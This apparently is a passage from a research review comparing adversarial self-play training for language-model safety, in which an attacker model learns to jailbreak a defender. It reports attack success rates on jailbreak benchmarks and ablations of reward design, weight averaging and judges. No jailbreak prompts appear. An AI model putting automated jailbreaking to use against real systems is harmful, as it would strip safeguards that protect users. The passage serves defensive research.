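The full version of AdvGame generates its training texts with a running average of each model's recent weights, which makes learning more stable. Without this averaging, attacks succeeded more often against AdvGame than against Self-RedTeam on both HarmBench and WildJailbreak. The swapped reward alone is therefore not enough to make AdvGame safer than Self-RedTeam.

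The version with GRPO is the closest to Self-RedTeam. Paulus and colleagues name two main differences, the non-zero-sum reward and the separate weights. The two methods also use different judges and reinforcement learning algorithms, and Self-RedTeam adds ordinary fine-tuning. The GRPO version did much better than Self-RedTeam on WildJailbreak, but the difference on HarmBench was only two points.

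The second row gives a rough idea of how much the attacker's reward could matter. When the attacker received no reward for breaking the defender, the attack success rate rose by 8 points on WildJailbreak, 5 on DAN and less than 1 on HarmBench. Changing the judge or removing the averaging had a larger effect on all three benchmarks. A zero-sum reward could still do worse than no reward if it filled training with prompts that provoke gibberish.

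Wen and colleagues found a different pattern when they stopped training MAGIC's attacker. Attacks on WildJailbreak then succeeded 13% of the time, compared with 20% for the full system, but the model answered 81% of benign requests on XSTest, compared with 95%. Training the attacker therefore made this defender more helpful, but not safer on WildJailbreak. Since MAGIC's attacker also earns reward when the defender refuses a benign request, it may have given the defender practice at telling benign requests from harmful ones.

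La Malfa and colleagues kept the zero-sum reward but froze the base model and gave each role its own small set of trainable weights. The resulting defenders were generally safer than Self-RedTeam's, and the attackers succeeded about 10% more often when the two systems played each other. Separate weights may explain part of AdvGame's advantage, though this experiment also changed the number of weights being trained. Bullwinkel and colleagues varied how rewards were normalised, how the players alternated and the attacker's early training, but not how the players' rewards were related.

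A direct test would compare two AdvGame runs that differ only in the attacker's preferences. One would use the swapped criteria, and the other would reverse the defender's preferences. A third run could also reverse them but use a judge that ranks gibberish above harmful answers, to test whether the problem comes from the zero-sum form or from how the judge scores gibberish. In each run, the trainer would need to record how often the defender writes gibberish, how varied the attacker's prompts are, and how many attacks succeed.
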